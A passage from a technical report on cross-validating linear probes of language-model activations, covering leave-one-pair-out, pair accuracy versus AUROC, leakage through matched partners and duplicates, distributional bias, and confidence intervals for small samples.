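The loss is at most about one and a half points here, less than the sampling error of any study of this size.

For the average score of a mean-difference direction, leave-one-out has lower variance than k-fold cross-validation, despite the common objection that its nearly identical training sets give it high variance. Dividing the pairs into k folds leaves out all products between pairs in the same fold, and the variance formula above applies with k in place of the number of runs. The noise term grows by a factor of k/(k − 1), an increase of 25% for five folds and 0.5% for leave-one-out with 200 pairs. Repeating 5-fold cross-validation with new random splits reduces this extra variance. Averaged over all possible splits, every product of two different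 pairs gets the same weight, and the result is exactly T. For accuracy, repetition leaves the bias in the table unchanged because each direction is still computed from the same amount of data.

No such formula covers probes in general, and the evidence for them comes from simulations and real data. Molinaro, Simon and Pfeiffer (2005), in *Prediction error estimation*, compared resampling methods on simulated data and on gene-expression and protein data, where studies typically have fewer than 100 samples and thousands of features. In small samples, the in-sample error and the error from a single train-test split were seriously biased. Leave-one-out and 10-fold cross-validation were among the least biased methods for all the classifiers tested, including diagonal discriminant analysis, which is close to a mean difference with rescaled coordinates.

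Leave-one-out, 5-fold and 10-fold cross-validation and the .632+ bootstrap shared the lowest mean squared error (variance plus squared bias), although 5-fold was not listed among the least biased methods. The .632+ bootstrap, which combines in-sample error with error on examples left out of random resamples, was quite biased in small samples with a strong signal. The differences between methods shrank as samples grew. These results give no strong reason to prefer leave-one-out to 10-fold for a probe, as long as both keep matched pairs together.

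The choice can then depend on compute. With 200 pairs and a logistic probe at each of 80 layers, leave-one-pair-out needs 16,000 fits, 5-fold needs 400, and 5-fold repeated 20 times needs 8,000. For mean differences and ridge probes, the shortcuts remove most of the computation needed to leave out one pair at a time.

A study may also have good reason to leave out more than one pair. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) wrote short stories from 11 templates covering eight types of scenario, and probed language models for features such as whether a character acted intentionally. They trained each probe on seven scenario types and tested it on the eighth, so the probe could not gain accuracy by recognising a familiar template. Leave-one-pair-out would have been an easier test, because other stories of the same type would have stayed in the training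 data.

### Pair accuracy and AUROC

The loop produces two held-out scores per pair, and it is tempting to use them for any metric. But shared content cancels in pair accuracy and not in AUROC, and the gap between the two grows with the spread of that content. If the condition shifts the score by g, the content has standard deviation c and the leftover terms have standard deviation s, all normally distributed, then for a fixed readout

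pair accuracy = Φ(g / (s√2))
AUROC = Φ(g / √(2(c² + s²))).

With g = 1 and s = 0.5, the values are as follows.

| Content spread c | Pair accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy with the best single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

A study with a content spread of 2 could truthfully report that its readout picks the correct member of 92% of pairs. A monitor using the same readout on single inputs would have an AUROC of 0.63 and classify 60% of them correctly. Pair accuracy better measures whether the condition shifts the activations consistently, while AUROC is closer to the monitor's task.

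Averaging AUROC over folds can hide this difference. In leave-one-pair-out, each fold contains one positive and one negative, so its only comparison is between matched partners. A script that computes AUROC in each fold and averages the results therefore reports pair accuracy, 0.92 in this example, as AUROC. If 20 pairs are split into 10 folds, each fold has two pairs, half of its comparisons are matched, and the average is about 0.78. The problem shrinks as folds grow, since only one in 40 comparisons is matched in a fold of 40 pairs.

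### Scores from different folds

Computing one AUROC from the pooled held-out scores of all folds would instead compare a_i, scored by one direction, with b_j, scored by another. If the two readouts differ in offset or scale, the comparison partly reflects that difference.

In an extreme case, pooling held-out scores can give an AUROC of 0 for a readout that contains no information. Suppose a "probe" ignores the activations and outputs the share of positives in its training data. If one example at a time is left out of a set of 15 positives and 15 negatives, the output is 14/29 when the held-out example is positive and 15/29 when it is negative. Every positive therefore scores below every negative, and the pooled AUROC is 0. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar constant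 function for which the pooled AUROC is 1.

Leaving out a matched pair removes one example of each class, so the class shares stay the same and this error disappears. A smaller error remains because each pair is scored along a different direction. Activations often have a large average vector μ, which makes the scores of pairs i and j differ in offset by (d_j − d_i)·μ/(n − 1). Both members of a pair receive the same offset, so it favours neither condition, but it adds scatter to comparisons between pairs. Subtracting the training centre in each round, as in step 2 of the algorithm, removes most of this scatter.

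Leave-pair-out cross-validation avoids the problem by scoring both examples in every comparison with the same readout. Montoya Perez and colleagues credit it to a 2011 study by Airola and colleagues. For each pair of a positive example i and a negative example j, the researcher removes both, refits the readout on the remaining examples, and checks whether i scores above j. The AUROC estimate is the share of these comparisons that are correct, with ties counting half. *On The Smoothness of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators Of Classifier Performance* (2019) defines the same estimator as the leave-one-out estimator for AUROC, a statistic that needs one observation from each class.

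Montoya Perez and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets of 30 examples, with 10,000 repetitions per setting. For ridge regression on data without signal, leave-pair-out gave an average AUROC close to the correct 0.5. Pooled leave-one-out gave an average that was clearly too low with 10 features, but this bias disappeared with 1,000, which is closer to the number of features in activation studies. When the data contained a signal, all the estimates were slightly low because each fit used fewer examples than the final model. The team also drew repeated samples of 30 points from prostate scans of 20 patients and used the remaining points to measure the true AUROC. For ridge regression, pooled leave-one-out was again much too low, and leave-pair-out was almost unbiased.

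Leave-one-pair-out differs from the similarly named leave-pair-out. Leave-one-pair-out removes two matched inputs at a time and estimates pair accuracy, so 200 matched pairs give 200 comparisons. Leave-pair-out estimates AUROC by removing each combination of one positive and one negative, whether or not they share content, which gives 40,000 comparisons on the same data.

Applying leave-pair-out unchanged to matched data would also cause leakage. If a_i and b_j come from different matched pairs, removing only those two leaves their partners b_i and a_j in the training data. The remedy is to remove both matched pairs, all four activations, before comparing a_i with b_j. For a mean-difference direction this again needs no refitting:

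m_(−ij) = (n m − d_i − d_j) / (n − 2),

and the comparison is correct if m_(−ij)·(a_i − b_j) is positive. Running through every ordered choice of two different pairs gives 39,800 comparisons for 200 pairs, and their average estimates the AUROC on inputs with unrelated content.

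## When leave-one-out gives the wrong answer

A leave-one-out score can be badly wrong if the researcher removes one activation at a time instead of one matched pair. Each removal changes the balance of labels in the training data and leaves the activation's partner in that data, and either effect can push the score well below chance on pure noise. The score can also be too high if the training data still contain a copy of the held-out activation.

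### A shift in the training labels

Take N examples with labels 1 and 0 and an average label ȳ. Removing example i leaves a training set whose average label is

ȳ_(−i) = (N ȳ − y_i) / (N − 1).

Leaving out a positive example lowers the average training label, and leaving out a negative raises it. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this distributional bias. The average can take only two values, 1/(N − 1) apart, so the uninformative probe in the previous section, which output the share of positives in its training data, scored every positive below every negative and had a pooled AUROC of 0. Austin and colleagues negated that output, and the resulting dummy predictor reached an AUROC of 1 on random data.

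Real classifiers usually score too low, because one that finds little signal predicts values close to the training average. To measure the effect, Austin and colleagues generated random labels, 10% to 90% of them positive, and gave each example 20 random features. Most of their datasets had 250 to 300 examples. The correct AUROC is 0.5, but logistic regression with an L2 penalty averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Random forests and a five-nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 0.48. Leaving out more examples at a time reduces the bias but does not remove it. On balanced data, the dummy predictor's AUROC fell to 0.76 with four examples left out at a time, and across all class balances it averaged 0.55 with 100 left out.

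Leave-one-out can also underestimate accuracy. In a balanced dataset, removing one example always makes the opposite class the majority, so a classifier that predicts the majority class gets every left-out example wrong. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* described the same problem earlier in gene-expression data. It also showed that the bias affects some classifiers more than others, so it can change which one looks best.

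How much a probe loses depends on its penalty. In the random data, the AUROC was 0 at every strong penalty Austin and colleagues tried and 0.48 at the weakest. A rough calculation shows why. If the held-out probabilities otherwise scatter with standard deviation s, the shift of 1/(N − 1) gives a pooled AUROC without signal of about

Φ(−1 / ((N − 1) s √2)).

With 400 examples, this is 0.49 when s is 0.1 and 0.24 when s is 0.0025. A lightly penalised probe with thousands of coordinates produces widely scattered probabilities, which may be why Montoya Perez and colleagues no longer saw the bias with 1,000 features. A strong penalty can bring the bias back by moving the probabilities closer together.

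The bias therefore also distorts the choice of penalty. When Austin and colleagues reanalysed a dataset on side effects of immunotherapy in melanoma patients, the penalty that scored best under ordinary leave-one-out was several orders of magnitude weaker than the one that scored best after they corrected the bias.

### Restoring the balance

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* corrects for this bias by also dropping one randomly chosen negative from the training data whenever a positive is left out, and vice versa. Every round then has the same class shares, and on random data the average AUROC returned to about 0.5. The journal version adds a proof that training and test examples follow the same distribution under this correction, so it cannot inflate the score.

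Austin and colleagues also tested rebalancing on 49 datasets from the University of California, Irvine's public repository, each cut down to two classes and 50 examples. The median AUROC of penalised logistic regression was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with rebalancing. Several datasets had an AUROC of 0 before the correction, and none was below 0.4 after it. Scores barely changed on datasets that were easy to classify. In four reanalyses of published biomedical classifiers, the gain was only 0.005 to 0.021. The simulations on random data support the correction, but higher scores on real data don't prove that it is right, because the true values there are unknown.

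Austin and colleagues advise against the seemingly easier remedy of rescaling each round's predictions by the predictions on its training data, because it gave a one-nearest-neighbour classifier an AUROC above 0.8 on random data with very unequal classes.

Leaving out a matched pair avoids the bias without any correction, because it removes one example of each class. Austin and colleagues simulated a similar scheme on balanced random data, leaving out one positive and one negative at a time, and the AUROC averaged 0.50.

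In paired data, random rebalancing is no substitute for leaving out both members of a pair. With 200 pairs, it drops the left-out activation's partner in only one round out of 200 on average. In the other rounds, the partner stays in the training data, and the proof does not cover this case because it assumes independent examples.

### When the partner stays in training

The pair model from the first section shows what the partner does. Measure the shared content u_i from its average over all pairs, so that it has mean zero. Leave out a_i and keep b_i. The mean-difference direction is then

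w = (mean of the other a's) − (mean of all the b's),

and the second mean contains b_i/n, which carries the content u_i/n. Averaging over the other pairs and over the leftover terms ε gives

w ≈ δ − u_i/n.

The score of a_i = u_i + δ/2 + ε_i is therefore, on average,

w·a_i ≈ |δ|²/2 − |u_i|²/n,

apart from terms in δ·u_i that average to zero across pairs. The first part is the correct held-out score. The second part is never positive, so it pushes a_i towards condition b. If the researcher leaves out b_i and keeps a_i, every sign reverses, and the extra term +|u_i|²/n pushes b_i towards condition a. Both members move towards the wrong class, because each resembles its partner and the partner has the opposite label.

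The gap between the average scores of the two conditions shrinks from |δ|² to |δ|² − 2 tr(C)/n, where C is the covariance matrix of the content. The gap becomes negative when the content varies enough. An ordinary random split causes the same problem for most of the test set. If 80% of the rows go into training, about 80% of the test rows have their partner in the training set, and the n in the formula becomes the number of training examples in the partner's class.

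The table continues the earlier example, with 200 pairs, 200 dimensions and |δ|² = 1. The leftover terms of each activation have variance 0.5 in every dimension. A single activation counts as correct if its centred score has the right sign.

| Content variance per dimension | Accuracy with the whole pair left out | Accuracy with only the scored activation left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
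| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

Shared content lowers the accuracy on single activations even when the researcher leaves out the whole pair, but keeping the partner in training lowers it much more. If the condition had no effect and the content variance were 1, the accuracy in the last column would be about 0.21. A result far below chance is therefore not evidence of a real signal with its sign reversed.

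Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found this error in his own pipeline. He trained logistic probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect passages that contradict what the model has learned, using NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the answer in a passage with a different name or date. Each example has a version with the conflict and a version without it, giving 852 activations. The layer 8 probe had a held-out accuracy of 0.244 when Yen split the rows at random, and 0.56 when he kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split. Reversing the sign of the first probe would have raised its accuracy to 0.756, making a weak probe look fairly good.

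The best layer in Yen's study reached about 0.88 with the correct split. The formula suggests that a leaky split distorts accuracy most where the condition's shift is small compared with the content, so it may affect some layers much more than others. Yen concludes that researchers cannot use held-out accuracy from such a split to choose a layer.

### Leakage that raises the score

A training example that shares content with the left-out example adds about |u_i|²/n to the left-out example's score in favour of the training example's label. This biases leave-one-out accuracy downward if the two examples have opposite labels and upward if they have the same label.

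Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, probed a small language model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, for which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper split the data at random by row instead of by pair. As a result, for one probe that judged single replies, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data. That probe's accuracy was 21.75%, which Kirin took as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies. When he split by pair, the same kind of probe reached 54.9% accuracy, and he withdrew the claim.

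Kirin's other probe used the difference between the two replies. Each pair supplied two rows, d_i with a positive label and −d_i with a negative label. If d_i is in the test set and −d_i is in training, subtracting the negative row adds d_i/n to a mean-difference direction, which restores the self-term. Kirin used a logistic probe without an offset, so fitting one row correctly also guarantees a correct answer on the other. Its accuracy was 84.5% in the first version and 61.5% after he split the data by pair. The first figure came from 1,000 examples and the second from a study of 40,000 pairs, so the split was not the only change, but Kirin attributes the inflated result to leakage.

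Exact duplicates can have the same effect. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned pairs of models on correct or incorrect answers and trained probes to tell their activations apart. As a control, she fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty. The probe also separated these almost perfectly, which made her suspect the evaluation. She compared the activation vectors bit by bit and found duplicates and near-duplicates on both sides of the cross-validation split. These arose because she averaged activations over all tokens in each input, and some responses were short or followed a template. A probe could classify a test vector correctly because the training data contained a copy of it.

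Zolfaghari then put every cluster of duplicates into a single fold. The control probe's AUROC was still about 0.99 to 1.00, so although the duplicates made leakage possible, they cannot be the main reason for the near-perfect scores. Fine-tuning itself seems to cause changes that a linear probe can detect, whatever the training data contain.

An audit in *PRISM* (2026) found another real leak whose measured effect was small. The audited probe, published by Abdelnabi and Salem in 2025, was meant to detect when a model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. In the released code, 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appeared word for word in the training data, and 676 of all 1,370 test examples had their paired example there. A classifier that saw only the words of the sentences scored 96.5% on the leaky split and 96.0% after the auditors removed both problems. The auditors did not rerun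 the activation probe, so how much the leaks inflated its score is unknown.

### When grouping makes no difference

Grouped cross-validation keeps all related examples in the same fold. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) compared it with ordinary cross-validation in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They built 1,400 worked arithmetic problems from 500 base problems, some correct and some with an error inserted into an earlier step, and trained probes to detect the error. The ordinary five-fold split could put variants of one base problem in both the training and test data, which the grouped split prevented. Across five model configurations, the AUROC was 0.991 to 0.997 with the ordinary split and 0.992 to 0.998 with the grouped split. The two scores never differed by more than 0.003, and the grouped score was slightly higher in four of the five configurations.

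There are several possible reasons. The inserted errors shift the activations strongly, and a score of 0.99 has little room to rise. The leaks may also partly cancel, because training on a problem's correct version pushes predictions for its faulty versions towards the wrong label, while training on its other faulty versions pushes them towards the right one. All 500 problems also came from just 12 templates. Grouping by problem leaves other problems from the same template in training, so this comparison doesn't measure leakage through templates.

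Two more studies found small differences. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used probes to predict quantities that change slowly along a sequence, so a random split places test positions between very similar training positions. For three families of sequences, testing instead on a separate stretch or a different sequence changed the R² (the share of variance explained) by at most 0.03. A fourth family was the main exception, and the paper did not test why. In Zolfaghari's main experiment, grouping by question lowered the AUROC by at most 0.0192. An ungrouped score is therefore not necessarily wrong, but a researcher can find out only by running the grouped version.

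### Choosing what to leave out

The unit to leave out is the largest set of examples that share something new inputs would not share with the training data. This set is often larger than a pair, but it is just the pair if the researcher wrote every question separately.

| How the examples arose | What to leave out together |
|---|---|
| One question, shown once in each condition | The pair |
| One question in five wordings, each shown in both conditions | The base question, with all ten prompts |
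| Many problems from a few templates, when new inputs will use other templates | The template, with all its problems |
| Several passages from each article or conversation | The source document |
| Identical or nearly identical inputs | The whole cluster |

If new inputs will come from the same templates, leaving out the base problem is enough. Leaving out whole topics or prompt wordings is a harder test, because it measures generalisation to new ones. When examples overlap in several ways, researchers should link any two that share a question, document or duplicate and leave out the whole linked set. The two conditions stay balanced if each set contains only complete pairs. In unpaired data, removing a set can change the class proportions in the training data, which can bring distributional bias back into pooled scores.

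A score that falls as the held-out unit grows is a sign of leakage. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) shows this for a model that predicts when programmers will delete a line of code. The model's ranking score was 0.83 with a split by file, about 0.75 with a split by commit (a batch of changes made together) and 0.72 when it predicted later data. Lines from one commit tend to have similar lifetimes, and the split by file put them in both the training and test sets. A split by project gave the lowest score, but it measured how well the model transfers to unseen projects.

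Some safeguards are easy to automate. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a companion to his preference paper, Kirin's code checks that no question has answers in both the training and test data. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning each unit to training or test by a hash of its name (a fixed number computed from the text), because a random shuffle can move units across the split unnoticed when the dataset grows. It also warns that balancing topics between classes does not fix a leaky split.

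### Checking for duplicates

Grouping by question misses duplicates that the researcher doesn't know about, so it takes a separate check:

1. Compare the token sequences that the model actually received, after formatting and truncation. Kirin's second version cut long conversations at the end, where the two replies differ, and this made both members identical in 615 of 8,000 held-out pairs. Another 34 pairs had identical texts to begin with. His script counted all 649 as errors, which lowered accuracy from 60.6% (with ties counted as half correct) to 56.5%.
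2. Compare the activations at the layer under study. Exact equality finds some duplicates, but rounding can make two runs of the same input differ slightly, so near-equality matters as well.
3. For each test example, find the closest training example after subtracting the average activation. Read the texts of the closest matches, and put those that are nearly the same into one group.
4. Rerun the evaluation with these groups, and count how many groups have members on both sides of any split. The count should be zero.

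Near-duplicates can also make a flexible probe look better than a simple one. *Refnd* (2026) compared a linear model with a small neural network on biological sequences. With a random split, the linear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.599 with the true values, and the neural network's had a correlation of 0.664. When the split limited the similarity between training and test sequences, both correlations fell to about 0.51.

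## How precisely a few hundred samples can measure a readout

Leaving out the right unit removes the bias from a score, but the score still depends on which pairs the researcher happened to collect. If a readout ranks 80 of 100 new pairs correctly, its true accuracy could easily be 72% or 86%. Cross-validated scores are even less certain, because each pair also helps fit the directions that score the others.

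### A fixed readout on new pairs

Suppose that a researcher fitted a direction some time ago and now tests it on n new, independent pairs. Each pair is either correct or wrong, so the number of correct pairs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. If p̂ is the observed accuracy, the textbook 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

When a readout gets 80% of pairs correct, the margin of error is 7.8 percentage points with 100 pairs and 5.5 with 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

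The formula fails when nearly every pair is correct, which is common in probing studies. If all 100 pairs are correct, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval has no width, as if the researcher knew that the readout never makes a mistake. Wilson's interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate value p instead of from p̂. It contains every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96,

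and solving for p gives the limits

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

When every pair is correct, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), or 96.3% for 100 pairs.

| Correct pairs | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 72.2% to 87.8% | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| 160 of 200 | 74.5% to 85.5% | 73.9% to 85.0% |
| 98 of 100 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
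| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

Small language-model benchmarks have the same problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also contained it less often than they should. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to the stated level. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these over the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which is usually wider than necessary. The choice matters when 98 or 100 of 100 answers are correct, but hardly at all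 when 80 are.

All of these intervals assume independent pairs. In the earlier example of 40 questions with five wordings each, a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes within a question makes the variance of the accuracy 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times the binomial value, so the 200 pairs are about as informative as 67 independent ones. Clustered standard errors estimate this correlation from the data, but in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues they also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions.

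### Cross-validation adds more noise

Few small studies can afford a separate test set, so the accuracy they report usually comes from cross-validation. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how far such an accuracy typically falls from the truth. He drew two classes from overlapping normal distributions, trained a linear support vector machine that was about 75% accurate, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. He repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. His summary of these simulations and of tests on brain-imaging data gives the following margins:

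| Samples | Margin that contains about 90% of errors |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

These margins run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so a 95% interval would be about a fifth wider. For 100 samples, the binomial formula alone gives about ±7 points over the same percentile range.

In Varoquaux's simulations, the standard error across folds underestimated the actual error in accuracy. This standard error is the standard deviation of accuracy across folds divided by the square root of the number of folds. It was 0.73 times the actual error for leave-one-out and 0.26 times the actual error for 50 random 80/20 splits. With 100 samples, the 50 splits gave a calculated margin of ±2.0 points when the actual margin was ±8.1. Adding more splits keeps shrinking the calculated error, even though it adds no new data. The repeated splits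 did estimate the accuracy slightly better than leave-one-out, whose actual margin was ±10.3 points.

Part of the noise comes from fitting, but Varoquaux attributes most of it to the small number of test examples. He reran the simulation with a classifier built from the two known distributions, which needed no training, and the errors were very similar. A better probe or cross-validation scheme cannot remove the noise that comes from having few test examples.

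Large errors also distort a literature in which high scores are easier to publish. The brain-imaging studies Varoquaux collected had a median of 89 samples, and reported accuracy often fell as sample size increased. Selective publication would produce this pattern. But larger studies may also recruit more varied patients, who are harder to classify, so the decline alone doesn't prove selection.

### Why held-out outcomes depend on one another

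In leave-one-pair-out evaluation, each pair helps fit the directions that score all the other pairs, so the outcomes are dependent. The following calculation is original to this report. It uses a mean-difference direction and assumes that the condition has no effect, so the pair differences are independent with mean zero and covariance S.

The held-out score of pair i is

s_i = m_(−i)·d_i = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{k≠i} d_k·d_i.

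The product d_i·d_j appears in both s_i and s_j. If two pair differences happen to point in similar directions, each pushes the other's score up. If they point in opposite directions, each pushes the other's score down. All the other products in the two scores are uncorrelated, so

variance of s_i = tr(S²)/(n − 1)
covariance of s_i and s_j = tr(S²)/(n − 1)²
correlation = 1/(n − 1).

With 100 pairs, the correlation is only about 0.01, but every pair has 99 such correlations with others. Their total contribution to the variance of the sum is as large as that of the individual variances:

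variance of Σ s_i = n v + n(n − 1) · v/(n − 1) = 2nv, where v is the variance of one score.

So the variance of the sum is twice what it would be for independent scores.

Accuracy depends only on the signs of the scores, which are less strongly correlated than the scores themselves. If the variation covers many directions, the scores of two pairs are approximately jointly normal. For normal variables with a small correlation r, the signs have a correlation of about 2r/π. The variance of the number of correct pairs is therefore the binomial variance multiplied by

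1 + (n − 1) · (2/π)/(n − 1) = 1 + 2/π ≈ 1.64,

and the standard deviation is larger by a factor of √1.64 ≈ 1.28, whatever the number of pairs.

Suppose a leave-one-pair-out evaluation gets 59 of 100 pairs correct. Under the binomial distribution, a readout without signal would do at least this well 4.4% of the time, which many researchers would report as significant. If the standard deviation is 6.4 pairs instead of the binomial 5, the probability is about 9%, and the readout would need 62 correct pairs to bring it below 5%.

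The normal approximation breaks down when nearly all the variation lies along one direction, but the answer hardly changes. In one dimension, the mean difference has only two possible directions, and it normally points the way most pairs do. A majority in either direction can therefore produce 59 correct pairs, which nearly doubles the binomial probability, to about 8.8%. A permutation test that refits the readout after each shuffle includes this dependence, so it is a safer test against chance than either calculation.

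The factor changes when there is a real signal. In the earlier example, with 200 pairs, an effective dimension of 200 and a held-out accuracy of 76%, a similar calculation gives a factor of about 1.17, so the 95% margin is about 6.9 points instead of the binomial 5.9. Most of the extra variance still comes from the products that two scores share. A smaller part arises because the fitted direction's accuracy varies from one sample to another.

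### What one run of cross-validation cannot reveal

The factor of 1.28 assumes no signal. Measuring the dependence from the data would make the error bar right whatever the signal, but Bengio and Grandvalet proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that this cannot be done in general from a single run of cross-validation.

The argument is short for leave-one-out. Let e_i be 1 if pair i is wrong and 0 otherwise, with mean μ and variance σ², and let γ be the covariance between any two outcomes. The variance of the average error is

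σ²/n + ((n − 1)/n) γ.

To estimate this, a researcher can use the average of the squares e_i², whose expectation is σ² + μ², and the average of the products e_i e_j, whose expectation is γ + μ². Getting the right multiples of σ² and γ requires weights of 1/n and (n − 1)/n. These add up to 1, so the estimate also contains an unwanted μ². Removing μ² would require weights that add up to 0, so no weights can meet both requirements. Bengio and Grandvalet show that more complicated formulas don't help, and that the same problem arises with any number of folds. It also arises when a researcher uses cross-validation to compare two methods on the same examples.

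The dependence shifts all the outcomes up or down together, and a single run contains only one such shift. Repeating the run with new folds does not solve the problem, because the repetitions use the same data.

The theorem rules out an estimator that is unbiased for every data distribution and fitting procedure, but it doesn't establish how large the bias is in a given study. Bengio and Grandvalet measured the terms of the variance for linear regression with 30 features. The covariance between folds made up a large part of the variance in small samples but little of it in large ones. When the data contained outliers, this covariance remained about as important as σ² even with 20 examples per feature.

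Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, tested confidence intervals in a setting closer to probing. They simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, only four of which carried any signal, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero. They computed 90% intervals from 10-fold cross-validation as if the outcomes were independent. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%. On average, the estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals should have been about 1.6 times as wide.

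This correction is larger than the 1.28 for a mean-difference direction, probably in part because a fit with an L1 penalty can select different features after a small change in the data.

Their remedy, nested cross-validation, gets around the theorem by doing more than one run:

1. Set one fold aside and run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining data.
2. Fit a model to the remaining data and measure its error on the fold set aside.
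3. Square the difference between the two error estimates.
4. Subtract the part of this squared difference that comes from the limited size of the fold.
5. Repeat over many random splits and average.

Nested cross-validation estimates how far a cross-validation estimate typically falls from the true error. With 200 examples and 1,000 features, its 90% intervals missed the true error 8% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary intervals, and were about 1.66 times as wide. The method needs roughly 1,000 times as many model fits, which is practical for one linear probe on 200 pairs but less so for a probe at each of 80 layers.

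*Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (2024) criticises nested cross-validation because it doesn't guarantee correct coverage in general, and because its coverage drops in large samples for flexible, nonparametric models. The second objection matters less for a small probing study, because the model is linear and the paper found nearly correct coverage in small samples.

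Other work supports the simple binomial error when the fitting procedure is stable, meaning that replacing one training example hardly affects the errors on new data. In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved that under this condition a normal interval becomes correct as the sample grows, including for leave-one-out. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, their variance estimate reduces to p̂(1 − p̂), the binomial formula. In their experiments on particle-physics and flight-delay data, 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. However, their smallest sample had 700 examples, and they chose settings that made the procedures stable.

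A mean-difference direction fitted to data without signal does not meet the condition of the leave-one-out theorem. By this reference's calculation, replacing one of 100 training pairs reverses the readout's classification of about 4.5% of new pairs. This share falls in proportion to 1/√n, but the theorem requires it to fall faster than 1/n. A strong signal makes the direction more stable, so the binomial error should be most misleading for readouts whose accuracy is close to chance.

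The two groups also estimate different things. Bayle and colleagues estimate the average accuracy of the particular directions fitted in the loop. Bates and colleagues construct their intervals for the accuracy of the one model fitted to all the data, although they show that cross-validation tracks this quantity poorly. For unpenalised linear regression with normal noise, they prove that, once the features are fixed, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. With regularisation, they found a weak connection. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) treats both the average over the fitted models and its expected value over new datasets as legitimate targets, and derives normal approximations for them. A paper should state which quantity its interval is for, because an interval that is right for one can be too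 narrow for another.

So for a leave-one-pair-out score, the Wilson interval is best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty. The calculations and simulations above suggest that the real interval is about 1.2 to 1.6 times as wide.

### Comparing two readouts on the same pairs

Researchers often want to know whether one readout is better than another. Suppose readout A ranks 160 of 200 new pairs correctly (80%) and readout B ranks 172 correctly (86%). Their Wilson intervals overlap widely. If the two results came from separate sets of 200 pairs, a standard two-proportion test would give p ≈ 0.11.

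Because both readouts scored the same pairs, the comparison can be more precise. Cross-tabulating their outcomes gives:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 152 | 8 |
| A wrong | 20 | 20 |

The readouts agree on 172 pairs, 152 that both classified correctly and 20 that both classified incorrectly. Only the 28 pairs on which they disagree help to decide which readout is better. If the readouts were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. Under that assumption, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 20 is 0.036 (McNemar's exact test, two-sided). The estimated difference is 6 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 11.

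The test requires the two disagreement counts, which the accuracies alone don't determine. With 160 and 172 correct pairs, the disagreements could split as unevenly as 0 to 12 (p = 0.0005) or as evenly as 28 to 40 (p ≈ 0.18). Papers that compare readouts therefore need to report both counts, or the outcome for each pair.

McNemar's test treats both readouts as fixed, so it is valid if the researcher fitted A and B on other data and used the 200 pairs only for testing. The result then applies to those two directions, not to the methods that produced them. For example, it does not show that logistic regression generally gives better directions than a difference of means, because another training set might reverse their ranking.

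If A and B are instead two methods refitted in a leave-one-pair-out loop, the 28 disagreements are no longer independent, and the p-value may be too small. This can be a bigger problem for a comparison than for a single accuracy, because taking the difference between two readouts cancels much of the noise from easy and difficult pairs, and noise from refitting makes up a larger share of what is left. Bayle and colleagues observed this when they made a neural network and a random forest less stable. Intervals for each method's own error remained accurate, but tests of the difference between methods produced too many false positives. The only test that kept its stated false-positive rate used a single split into training and test data, but it is less likely to detect a real difference.

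### The paired bootstrap

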